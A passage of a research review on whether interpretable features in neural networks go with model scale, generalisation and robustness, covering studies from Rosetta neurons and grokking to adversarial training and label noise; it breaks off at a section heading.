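*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) may explain how both sides could be right. The researchers studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond similarly in separately trained models. To find them, they ran two language models on the same roughly 10 million tokens and correlated each neuron's activity in one with every neuron's activity in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. They used language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and made a similar comparison of vision models with up to 5 billion.

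The number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed a power law:

R = c × Nᵃ

Here N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant that depends on the models compared, and *a* was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. If *a* is 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons grows about 10-fold over this range, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no trend with size, so the growth doesn't come just from having more neurons to match.

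Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain both results as competition for neurons. A feature that greatly improves predictions gets a neuron nearly to itself, and these features are the same across separately trained models. Less useful features share neurons, in combinations that differ from model to model and so are hard to match. In a larger model, more features can have their own neurons, but the number of features in superposition grows faster.

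*Learning Towards Emergence* found that a smaller share of neurons are monosemantic in larger models, but larger models could still have more monosemantic neurons in total. Image classifiers could show the same pattern, with Network Dissection measuring the growing number and the average scores measuring the shrinking share. A commenter on Olah's curve proposed a similar distinction between the total amount of a model's ability that people can understand and the fraction of its ability that they can understand.

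Two things weaken this evidence. First, part of the rise in selectivity could result from the shrinking share of neurons that are Rosetta neurons. If they were the most selective 10% of neurons in a small model and the most selective 2% in a large one, their average selectivity would be higher in the large model even if neurons in general had not changed. Second, two models can share a neuron that no one can describe. Rosetta neurons in larger models respond to more specialised material, such as code and mathematics, which may be clear only to experts.

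### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

SAE features should allow a fairer comparison between models, since they don't depend on which features happen to have their own neurons, but SAEs usually grow with the model. Heap and colleagues found that description scores rose with model size even when the weights were random. They gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, which meant 32,768 features for the smallest Pythia model and 262,144 for the largest. They suggest that features in a larger SAE are more specific, and so easier to tell apart.

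*SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, found almost nothing interpretable for one prompt in Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of about 16,000 features, but an SAE of about 65,000 features worked well. In the larger Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, even the smallest SAEs gave interpretable features. This suggests that larger models may be easier to interpret at a given SAE size, but the evidence is only the researchers' impressions of a few features.

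*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports the clearest upward trend, but Guide Labs built the paper's models with a component for human concepts, so the trend may not extend to ordinary models.

Researchers commonly expect larger models to spread a task over more components, which would make their circuits harder to follow. Venkatesh (2026) tested this in *Architecture, Not Scale* by removing attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The tasks included continuing a random sequence that had appeared earlier in the text and completing facts such as the capital of France.

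| Model | Removals needed, repeated sequences | Removals needed, facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 and Pythia models differ from each other much more than models of different sizes within either family. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the weights that determine what information they can pass on. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method.

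The removals also aren't equivalent, because removing one shared set of weights disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets, so each removal would affect seven heads. Six removals would affect 42, more than the 28 heads removed from Pythia-6.9B on the same task. The gap on facts is too large to explain this way. But in the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for facts were in the first layer, where damage can spoil the input to every later layer. A model could therefore fail without these heads even if they don't store or recall the facts, so a small count doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is understandable.

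### Chess programs that play better than people

The last part of Olah's curve concerns models that are stronger than people, and chess has had such models for years. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined whether it had still learned human concepts.

The researchers defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a value. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others were more intricate, such as mobility, which measures how freely a player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's. Many came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They then tried to predict each concept from a layer's activations h:

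predicted value = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

They fitted a sparse linear probe, choosing the weights w and the constant b to match known concept values, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A position determines the value of every concept, so a complicated enough probe could compute them from the board alone. A simple probe will probably succeed only if the network has already done most of the computation.

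Probes predicted many human concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations as it trained and grew stronger, which supports the idea that becoming more competent leads a model to learn human concepts. But probes find only the concepts that researchers look for, so they don't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge these concepts make up.

In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that were useful in play but uncommon in human games, and kept those they could teach to another network. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and got better at finding the right moves in similar positions. This matches Olah's expectation that models beyond human performance would have unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort. However, because the researchers had selected concepts that could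 be taught, the experiment provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that a model's thinking becomes less human as its performance improves. The researchers studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were up to about 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18.

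Their experiment doesn't show this, because it compares layers of one model, not weaker models with stronger ones. Early layers are closer to the description of the board, while later layers have to produce a judgement about a move. Later layers may discard information about the position after using it, which would make a human concept harder to detect even if the model had relied on it. The probes may also have had too few examples, since one that could read the activations for all 79 tokens of the input often did 10 to 15 percentage points worse than the others. Other networks also don't become steadily less interpretable with depth. In the image classifiers that Zimmermann and colleagues compared, average scores fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose, and dropped again in the last tenth.

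## Do interpretable features go with generalisation to new situations?

A network can do well on familiar data by memorising examples or by using patterns that happen to recur there, but neither helps much in a new situation. If the patterns that still hold in new situations are also the ones people can name, interpretability might go with generalisation even where it doesn't go with accuracy on familiar data.

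### Agents trained on more levels of a game

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest trend of this kind. The researchers trained convolutional networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could vary how many each network trained on. They chose seven different numbers of levels, trained two networks for each number, and tested the networks on new levels.

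To find features, they looked for eight combinations of channels in one layer of each network. For each combination, they displayed the parts of the game image that activated it and how it affected the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. Two researchers then rated the features without being told how many levels the network had trained on. The table averages the results over both networks and both raters.

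| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the networks differed in how well they handled new levels. Interpretability didn't rise with every increase in the number of training levels, though. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, networks became better at new levels, but their features became no easier to interpret.

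The ratings were also noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess that a network had been trained on few levels, because its estimates changed more smoothly. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

A more serious problem is that the ratings partly measured whether a feature was likely to generalise. The raters considered both whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. They marked a network down for relying on background objects, which are irrelevant to success. A person could easily recognise a feature for a background object, yet a network that relied on it would do badly on new levels.

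Hilton and colleagues explain the trend with their diversity hypothesis. It predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features for one level of abstraction, such as whole objects, when its training data are varied enough at that level, and usually won't when they are not. A network trained on 100 game levels can memorise what to do at each point, but one trained on 100,000 has to recognise obstacles wherever they appear. Features that detect obstacles are interpretable because people already have names for what they detect.

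CoinRun varies the layout of objects, but it has few visual patterns and its rules are simple. As the hypothesis predicts, the researchers found interpretable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to memorise arrangements of colours, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. But the researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and when they also varied the game's artwork, feature visualisation still produced only shapeless clouds of colour.

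If it is right, diversity is a confounder that both makes networks generalise and gives them interpretable features, so neither result need cause the other. This can be checked by comparing the two networks trained on the same number of levels. The network that completed more new levels had the higher average interpretability rating in only three of the seven pairs. There is therefore no sign of a link once diversity is fixed, but the test is weak because the networks in a pair never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points on new levels.

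The networks used at least some of the features. When the researchers edited a network's weights to stop it from using the feature for buzzsaws, it failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while its rate of other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the first rate to 32.20%, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

New CoinRun levels are also only a mild test of generalisation, because the coin is always at the far right. Agents trained on these levels tend to run to the far right even when the coin is elsewhere. An agent can therefore have a clear coin detector and handle thousands of new layouts without having learned to pursue coins.

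### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training data first and generalise much later, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network between these two stages. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

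The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It first represents *a* and *b* by sines and cosines of their angles. It then combines them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which amounts to adding the angles. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score:

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of *k*, called frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the α's are weights. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is correct. A single frequency would leave near-ties. For example, with just *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

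Ablation supported this account by showing that the network uses this structure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then applied two measures to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies, and it shows how well the algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they remove those frequencies, and it shows how well the network can do by memory alone.

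The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was building the algorithm and relying less on memory. Its loss on unseen pairs barely changed during this period and dropped only afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

Weight decay, a training term that penalises large weights, appears to drive the change. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, and the network never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues in which memorising and generalising circuits compete under weight decay. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

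*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memory to understanding a principle. That may be right about this network, but the result is weaker evidence that generalisation goes with interpretability as researchers usually measure it. Most of the neurons each follow a single frequency. A person who saw the number pairs that most activate one of them would probably find no pattern, so the network might score badly on standard interpretability tests even after it has generalised. Researchers could read the structure only after they applied the right mathematics.

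The researchers also did not have to know the solution beforehand. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers solve modular addition with this "Clock" algorithm and others with an unfamiliar but still understandable "Pizza" algorithm. Both have a simple circular structure. Simplicity may be what helps a network generalise, and it also makes an algorithm easier to work out. Similarly, Morcos and colleagues could distinguish memorising networks from others by removing random units, without interpreting any of them.

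The method is also hard to use for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues could compute their measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and the measures don't predict when accuracy will jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this use of frequencies is specific to modular addition. A task such as recognising dogs may have no comparably short algorithm.

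### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Knowing the mechanism a model uses for a task can help predict which unfamiliar inputs it will get wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They located the part of the model's activations that carried a key step of each task, then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter and checked whether the model still carried out the step.

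The researchers use a method they call counterfactual simulation to estimate how likely a model's answer to a new sentence is to be right. In one task, the model has to find the name that a sentence doesn't repeat. Suppose it correctly completes "Anna and Tom were working at the library. Tom decided to give a book to" with "Anna", the first name, and the right answer for a new sentence is the second name. The researchers copy the part of the activations that represents "first" or "second" from the new sentence into the one about Anna and Tom. If the model has represented the new sentence properly, it should now answer "Tom". They repeat this with several sentences the model is known to handle correctly. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely they judge the model's answer to the new sentence to be right.

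They compared it with two simpler methods. One takes the probability the model gives its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other is a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best result.

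| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name isn't repeated? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Avoid discussing Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
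| Avoid discussing Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and on average it improved on earlier methods by 13.84%. Its advantage was smaller when the researchers knew less about the mechanism. They knew only how the model picks one of the options on the exam, which covers subjects from law to algebra. On unchanged exam questions, confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation, at 0.810 against 0.785.

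The benefit comes partly from probing features that the model uses, not only from the more elaborate procedure. With the Chinese names, a probe of the activations that carried the key step scored 0.806, while the same kind of probe scored 0.541 on activations that played no part in it. But Huang and colleagues looked only for steps that people had already described, so the experiment can't show whether features that matter equally but have no description would predict mistakes just as well.

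Some activations in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but predicted its mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Networks that judge similarity as people do

A network can also resemble people in which things it treats as similar. This is separate from interpretability, because rotating a layer's activations can make its units polysemantic without changing the distances between images.

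Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity. They expected a U-shaped relationship between agreement with people and few-shot learning, which means learning a new class from a handful of examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "closer to the dog than to the car". If the learner's own view of similarity contradicts the teacher's in a fraction ε of comparisons, each comparison conveys this much information, in bits:

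C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The learner then needs about 1/C times as many comparisons as one that always agrees. This is 1.9 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 8.4 times as many at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the comparisons are useless. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a learner that nearly always disagrees can reverse each result.

The results did form a U, and the same pattern appeared on unusual images, such as photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. On these, the five networks most similar to people averaged 60% accuracy, the five least similar averaged 31%, and five of about average similarity averaged 10%. Across all the networks, similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well they learned from one example per class, after the researchers adjusted for ordinary accuracy.

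But the theory may not explain the U. A network whose similarity judgments were unrelated to people's would still agree with them half the time, so among networks with low similarity to people, the theory predicts good learning only for those that systematically contradict them. Differences between families of networks could also explain the U. All the BEiT models, for example, had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples. Pre-training on more images also tended to increase similarity and improve few-shot learning, so part of the correlation may come from training.

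An experiment that changes similarity directly gives better evidence. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with people's judgements of which of three images was the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model to give similar answers, used it to judge millions of new triplets, and trained other vision models to match its judgements. After this training, one classifier that had placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar colour or texture placed them near other animals instead.

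The models usually generalised better as a result. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The models also did better when they had to recognise a category from members they hadn't trained on, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. On photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But the SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renderings, according to Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

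Some of the improvement may come from learning from a strong model, however similar that model is to people. In the preprint, copying the large model without first adjusting it to human answers raised one classifier's agreement with people from 35% to 47%, while the full method raised it to 60%. But the large model itself got better at recognising unfamiliar members of a category when it trained on the judgements it had produced after the adjustment, which suggests that the human answers helped too.

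This is the best evidence that making a network more human-like can improve generalisation, but the training rewarded human-like similarity, not features that people can describe. Such training may also help only with things people judge well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding as a task where a network should match the laws of physics rather than human judgement.

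## Do interpretable features go with robustness to noise and attack?

A network can handle new situations well and still fail when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often too small for people to see, that an attacker chose in order to make the network answer wrongly. The panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon is a standard case. An attacker with access to the network can calculate the gradient of its loss, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

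altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many steps of this kind and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit. Adversarial training is one of the oldest and most effective defences. At each training step, developers attack the training images and train the network to label the altered versions correctly.

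Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with every weight either 0.02 or −0.02. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 2, to the score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A network can therefore be robust to noise and very vulnerable to attack, so each kind of robustness needs separate evidence.

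### Gradients that people can recognise

The gradient of a class's score can also serve as an explanation, since it shows which pixels affect the score most. In ordinary image classifiers, it often looks like visual noise. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Tsipras and colleagues, who found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed the parts of an image that people consider important. Other researchers made gradients clearer by penalising large gradients or limiting how fast a network's output could change, and both methods also improve robustness. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training made it much easier to generate pictures of a network's internal features that people could describe.

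Tsipras and colleagues suggested that a network can withstand small changes to its input only if it relies on patterns they don't affect. People ignore these changes too, so the network ends up working more like human vision.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation that ordinary networks are vulnerable to attack because they use predictive patterns that people can't see. They altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, then labeled them as that class. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example. New networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on ordinary images with correct labels. They could hardly have learned to recognize cats from pictures that looked like dogs to people, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

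Two later results qualify this explanation. Goh found limited evidence that the altered images also contained faint traces of more robust patterns, which could explain some of the learning. Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and these contained almost nothing that helped on ordinary images. This suggests that some adversarial examples only reflect errors specific to one network. But Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to produce these examples, and ordinary attacks often fool several networks.

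If ordinary networks benefit from invisible patterns, a network that stops using them should become less accurate on unaltered images. Accuracy did fall in experiments by Noack and colleagues, where a large classifier labelled 95.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training, 90.3% after adversarial training with small changes to the images, and 76.0% after adversarial training with changes four times as large. However, any strong constraint on training might lower accuracy in a similar way.

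A clear gradient is also different from an interpretable feature, because it shows how the network's output depends on pixels but gives little information about what each unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could predict the responses of units in nine networks to photographs. One network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and people predicted its units' responses about as well as those of the other networks.

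### Training for interpretable gradients

If interpretable gradients make a network robust, training it to have them should help it withstand attacks. Noack and colleagues tested this by giving the network a target for each training image, in the form of a map of the pixels that ought to matter. They minimised:

loss = classification loss − a × cos(gradient, target) + b × size of gradient

The gradient is of the correct class's score. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point in the same direction, so the second term rewards a match. The third term keeps the gradient small, and the constants *a* and *b* set how much each term counts.

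The researchers took most of their targets from an adversarially trained network. They made these clearer with SmoothGrad, averaging the gradients from 50 copies of an image with random noise added to each. They then set values close to the average to zero. For comparison, they also tried unsmoothed targets, targets from an ordinary network, and targets with randomly shuffled pixels. Another network had a penalty on the size of its gradients but no targets.

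The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range.

| Training | Unaltered images | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled targets | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
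| Smoothed targets from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Unsmoothed targets from a robust network | 85.4% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |

Even shuffled targets helped a great deal, although they show nothing that a person could recognise. The likely reason is that this training also made gradients smaller. For a small change to an image:

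change in score ≈ gradient · change in image

If an attacker can change the input only by a limited overall amount, the largest effect they can have is proportional to the length of the gradient. Halving the gradient's length therefore roughly halves the effect of the best small attack, whether or not people can interpret the gradient.

Gradient size can't explain the whole result, because unshuffled targets from the robust network raised accuracy under the weaker attack by another 17 percentage points. An experiment on handwritten digits supports this. Accuracy under attack fell as the researchers shuffled more of the pixels in each target, from 10% to 100%, even though the gradients also shrank, which should have made the network more robust.

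The experiment doesn't establish that the targets worked because people can interpret them. They came from an already robust network, so they may simply have passed on which pixels a robust network uses. Smoothed targets from an ordinary network sometimes picked out a bird's head or the rear of an aeroplane, but they worked no better than shuffled targets.

Noack and colleagues argue that the new network does more than copy the robust one, since smoothing the robust network's gradients usually improved the result. In one test on digits, the new network was right 41.2% of the time under attack, compared with 32.1% for the network that had supplied its targets. But smoothing also adds information about how the robust network behaves on slightly different images, which could help the new network resist attack even if people found the smoothed targets no clearer. The researchers judged the clarity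 of the targets by eye and didn't ask participants to rate them. Targets drawn by people, without the help of a robust network, would be a better test.

Two other studies that they describe avoid copying gradients from a robust network but have other limitations. Lanfredi and colleagues trained a two-class network so that its gradient pointed from each image towards its nearest neighbour in the other class. This made the network more robust than ordinary training did. Chan and colleagues trained a network so that its gradients contained enough information to reconstruct a natural image. The network withstood certain attacks, especially with some adversarial training added, but it is unclear whether it became more interpretable.

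### Why the two might go together

One explanation for the link is that regularisation makes networks both more interpretable and more robust. Regularisation is any training constraint that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, such as a penalty on large gradients. It could make the network harder to attack and remove visual noise from its gradients. If so, making a network more interpretable by other means wouldn't necessarily make it more robust.

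Alternatively, the features that attackers exploit may be the ones that people can't interpret. A network that stopped using them would become more robust and easier to interpret. Interpretable features would then be a sign of robustness even among networks with equally strong regularisation.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the best evidence for shared features, because regularisation alone doesn't explain why networks could learn from apparently mislabelled images. In 2022, Tsilivis and Kempe studied a mathematical approximation of very wide networks and also found useful patterns that people could not interpret. They calculated these patterns from the dataset and the approximation, without using any particular trained network, so their result shows that such patterns exist in the data but not that real networks use them.

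Shuffled targets improved robustness without adding anything interpretable, as one would expect from regularisation, but unshuffled targets improved it more. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. However, both are about patterns in images, and neither implies that each robust feature will have its own unit.

### Class selectivity has opposite effects on noise and attack

The experiments that changed class selectivity during training provide more direct evidence about units. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested networks trained this way on corrupted images and adversarial attacks. They used a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

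Lowering selectivity made both networks more accurate on corrupted images. On Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy rose by as much as 4%, and accuracy rose for all 15 types of corruption. Part of this gain reflects better accuracy overall rather than robustness, because lower selectivity also made the network more accurate on clean images. For example, if a network's accuracy rises from 50% to 52% on clean images and from 20% to 20.8% on corrupted ones, it still gets 60% fewer images right when they are corrupted.

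Leavitt and Morcos therefore also divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, lower selectivity improved robustness to 12 of the 15 corruption types on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of the 19 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a corruption that disturbs some units does less harm when the network spreads information about classes over more units.

Attacks had the opposite result. Higher selectivity made networks more robust to both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. When selectivity was lower, small changes in the input changed the output more, which made the networks easier to attack.

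Leavitt and Morcos also counted how many directions account for 90% of the variation in each layer's activations. Networks with low selectivity generally used more directions in their early layers. Attacks changed early activations along many more directions than ordinary corruptions did, and this difference was largest in the networks with low selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos think an attack can target exactly the directions the network uses, whereas a corruption often misses them.

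These results show that more selective units don't always make a network more robust. They are weaker evidence about interpretability, because selectivity is only a rough substitute for it. The benefit against attacks may also come from smaller gradients. Noack and colleagues found that penalising gradient size improved robustness without any interpretable targets, so rewarding selectivity might help by reducing gradient size. Testing networks with equal gradient size but different selectivity would show whether selectivity matters by itself.

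### Interpretable units and noise

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared features within one network. They scored the interpretability of each unit or direction by the average similarity among the five images that activated it most.

The researchers studied an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They tested both single units and directions found by grouping similar patterns of activation. More interpretable directions were less sensitive to small changes in the images that activated them most. The rank correlation was −0.18, so interpretability accounts for only about 3% of the variation in sensitivity rankings. When the researchers added random noise to images, the responses of more interpretable neurons also changed less, but this relationship was weak too.

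Colour could explain some of the link between interpretability and robustness. A unit that responds to the average colour of a large area is easy to interpret, because the images that activate it most look alike. Its response should also be stable, because random noise in individual pixels averages out. Klindt and colleagues found that colour strongly influenced which images their similarity measure grouped together, so such units would probably score well on it. These units could create a link even if interpretable units for shapes or objects were no more robust than others.

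A stable unit also does little to keep the network accurate under noise if the network hardly uses that unit. Klindt and colleagues propose that interpretable neurons may be more robust to attacks as well, but they tested only gradients and random noise.

### Learning from wrong labels

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest benefits from monosemantic features, but most of these are in learning from wrong or scarce training data rather than in robustness to altered inputs.

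They first trained a network with contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches the network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. They then kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. To get more monosemantic features, they either put the outputs through an SAE or kept them from being negative by adding a ReLU during contrastive training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, when the classifier was trained with some labels randomly changed.

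| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Features trained with a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of labels are wrong if the errors are spread over 99 other classes. About 10% of boathouse pictures are still labelled "boathouse", while each wrong label appears on only about 0.9% of them. The hard part is learning this pattern without memorising the errors.

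The benefits were smaller when the training labels were correct and the test images were unusual. Accuracy on sketches was 23.5% with ordinary features, 24.4% with SAE features and 25.2% with the ReLU. The gains on stylised and corrupted images were similar. On images with strong random noise, accuracy rose from about 29% to 31% with the SAE and 33% with the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks on images.

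They also trained the whole network on small numbers of labelled images. With a tenth of the usual training set, adding a ReLU raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9% but lowered accuracy on the training images from 88.5% to 83.6%. With the full training set, it raised accuracy on new images by only half a percentage point. Both results suggest that the ReLU made the network less likely to memorise its training data.

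### Whether sparsity alone could explain the gains

Both methods make features sparse as well as more monosemantic. A simple classifier has one weight for each feature and class, and a training image changes only the weights of the features it activates. If few features are active, the classifier has fewer weights it can use to memorise an image's wrong label. This would make it more robust to label noise even if nobody could describe the features.

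Changing the number of active features in the SAE had a large effect. It had 2,048 features in total.

| Active features per image | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 | 66.1% | 45.7% |
| 512 | 66.4% | 43.1% |
| 1,024 | 66.8% | 38.9% |
| No SAE | 66.8% | 34.5% |

Sparsity could explain this pattern, but so could monosemanticity if sparser features are easier to interpret. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need features that are equally sparse but less interpretable. An SAE with a frozen random encoder might provide them, since Korznikov and colleagues found that most features of such an SAE had poor descriptions.

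The measure of monosemanticity also depends on sparsity. Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of the images that activate a feature belong to the most common class among them. Ordinary features scored 1.0% on ImageNet-100, SAE features 7.2% and features trained with a ReLU 12.3%. With 100 equally common classes, a feature that is active on every image scores 1%, even if its strongest activations are all for dogs. The ordinary features probably scored so low because their outputs are almost never exactly zero. Even for the SAE, only about one in 14 of the images that activate a typical feature comes from its most common class.

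Accuracy also depends heavily on which layer the features come from. Contrastive learning usually adds a few extra layers during training, and the researchers took their features from the end of these layers. When they took ordinary features from before the extra layers, accuracy with 90% wrong labels dropped from 34.4% to 9.7%. This drop of about 25 percentage points is larger than the gain from either method of making features more monosemantic.

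Zhang and colleagues looked at which features the classifier used after training with 90% of the labels wrong. For images it classified correctly, the most active feature had an average monosemanticity score of 22.5%, compared with 16.3% for images it misclassified. The difference may come from the images, since a typical picture of a boathouse is easier to classify and also more likely to activate a feature specific to boathouses.

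The researchers also tried a sparse method of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model trained to avoid harmful answers. A judging model scored how harmful its answers to risky prompts were. Ordinary fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of reviews raised the average harm score from 4.83 to 7.90, while the sparse method lowered it to 3.53. But when they fine-tuned on general instructions, the two methods scored almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.04. They used the share of zero activations as a substitute for monosemanticity, so we can't tell from this experiment whether interpretability helped beyond sparsity.

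### A toy model of superposition and noise

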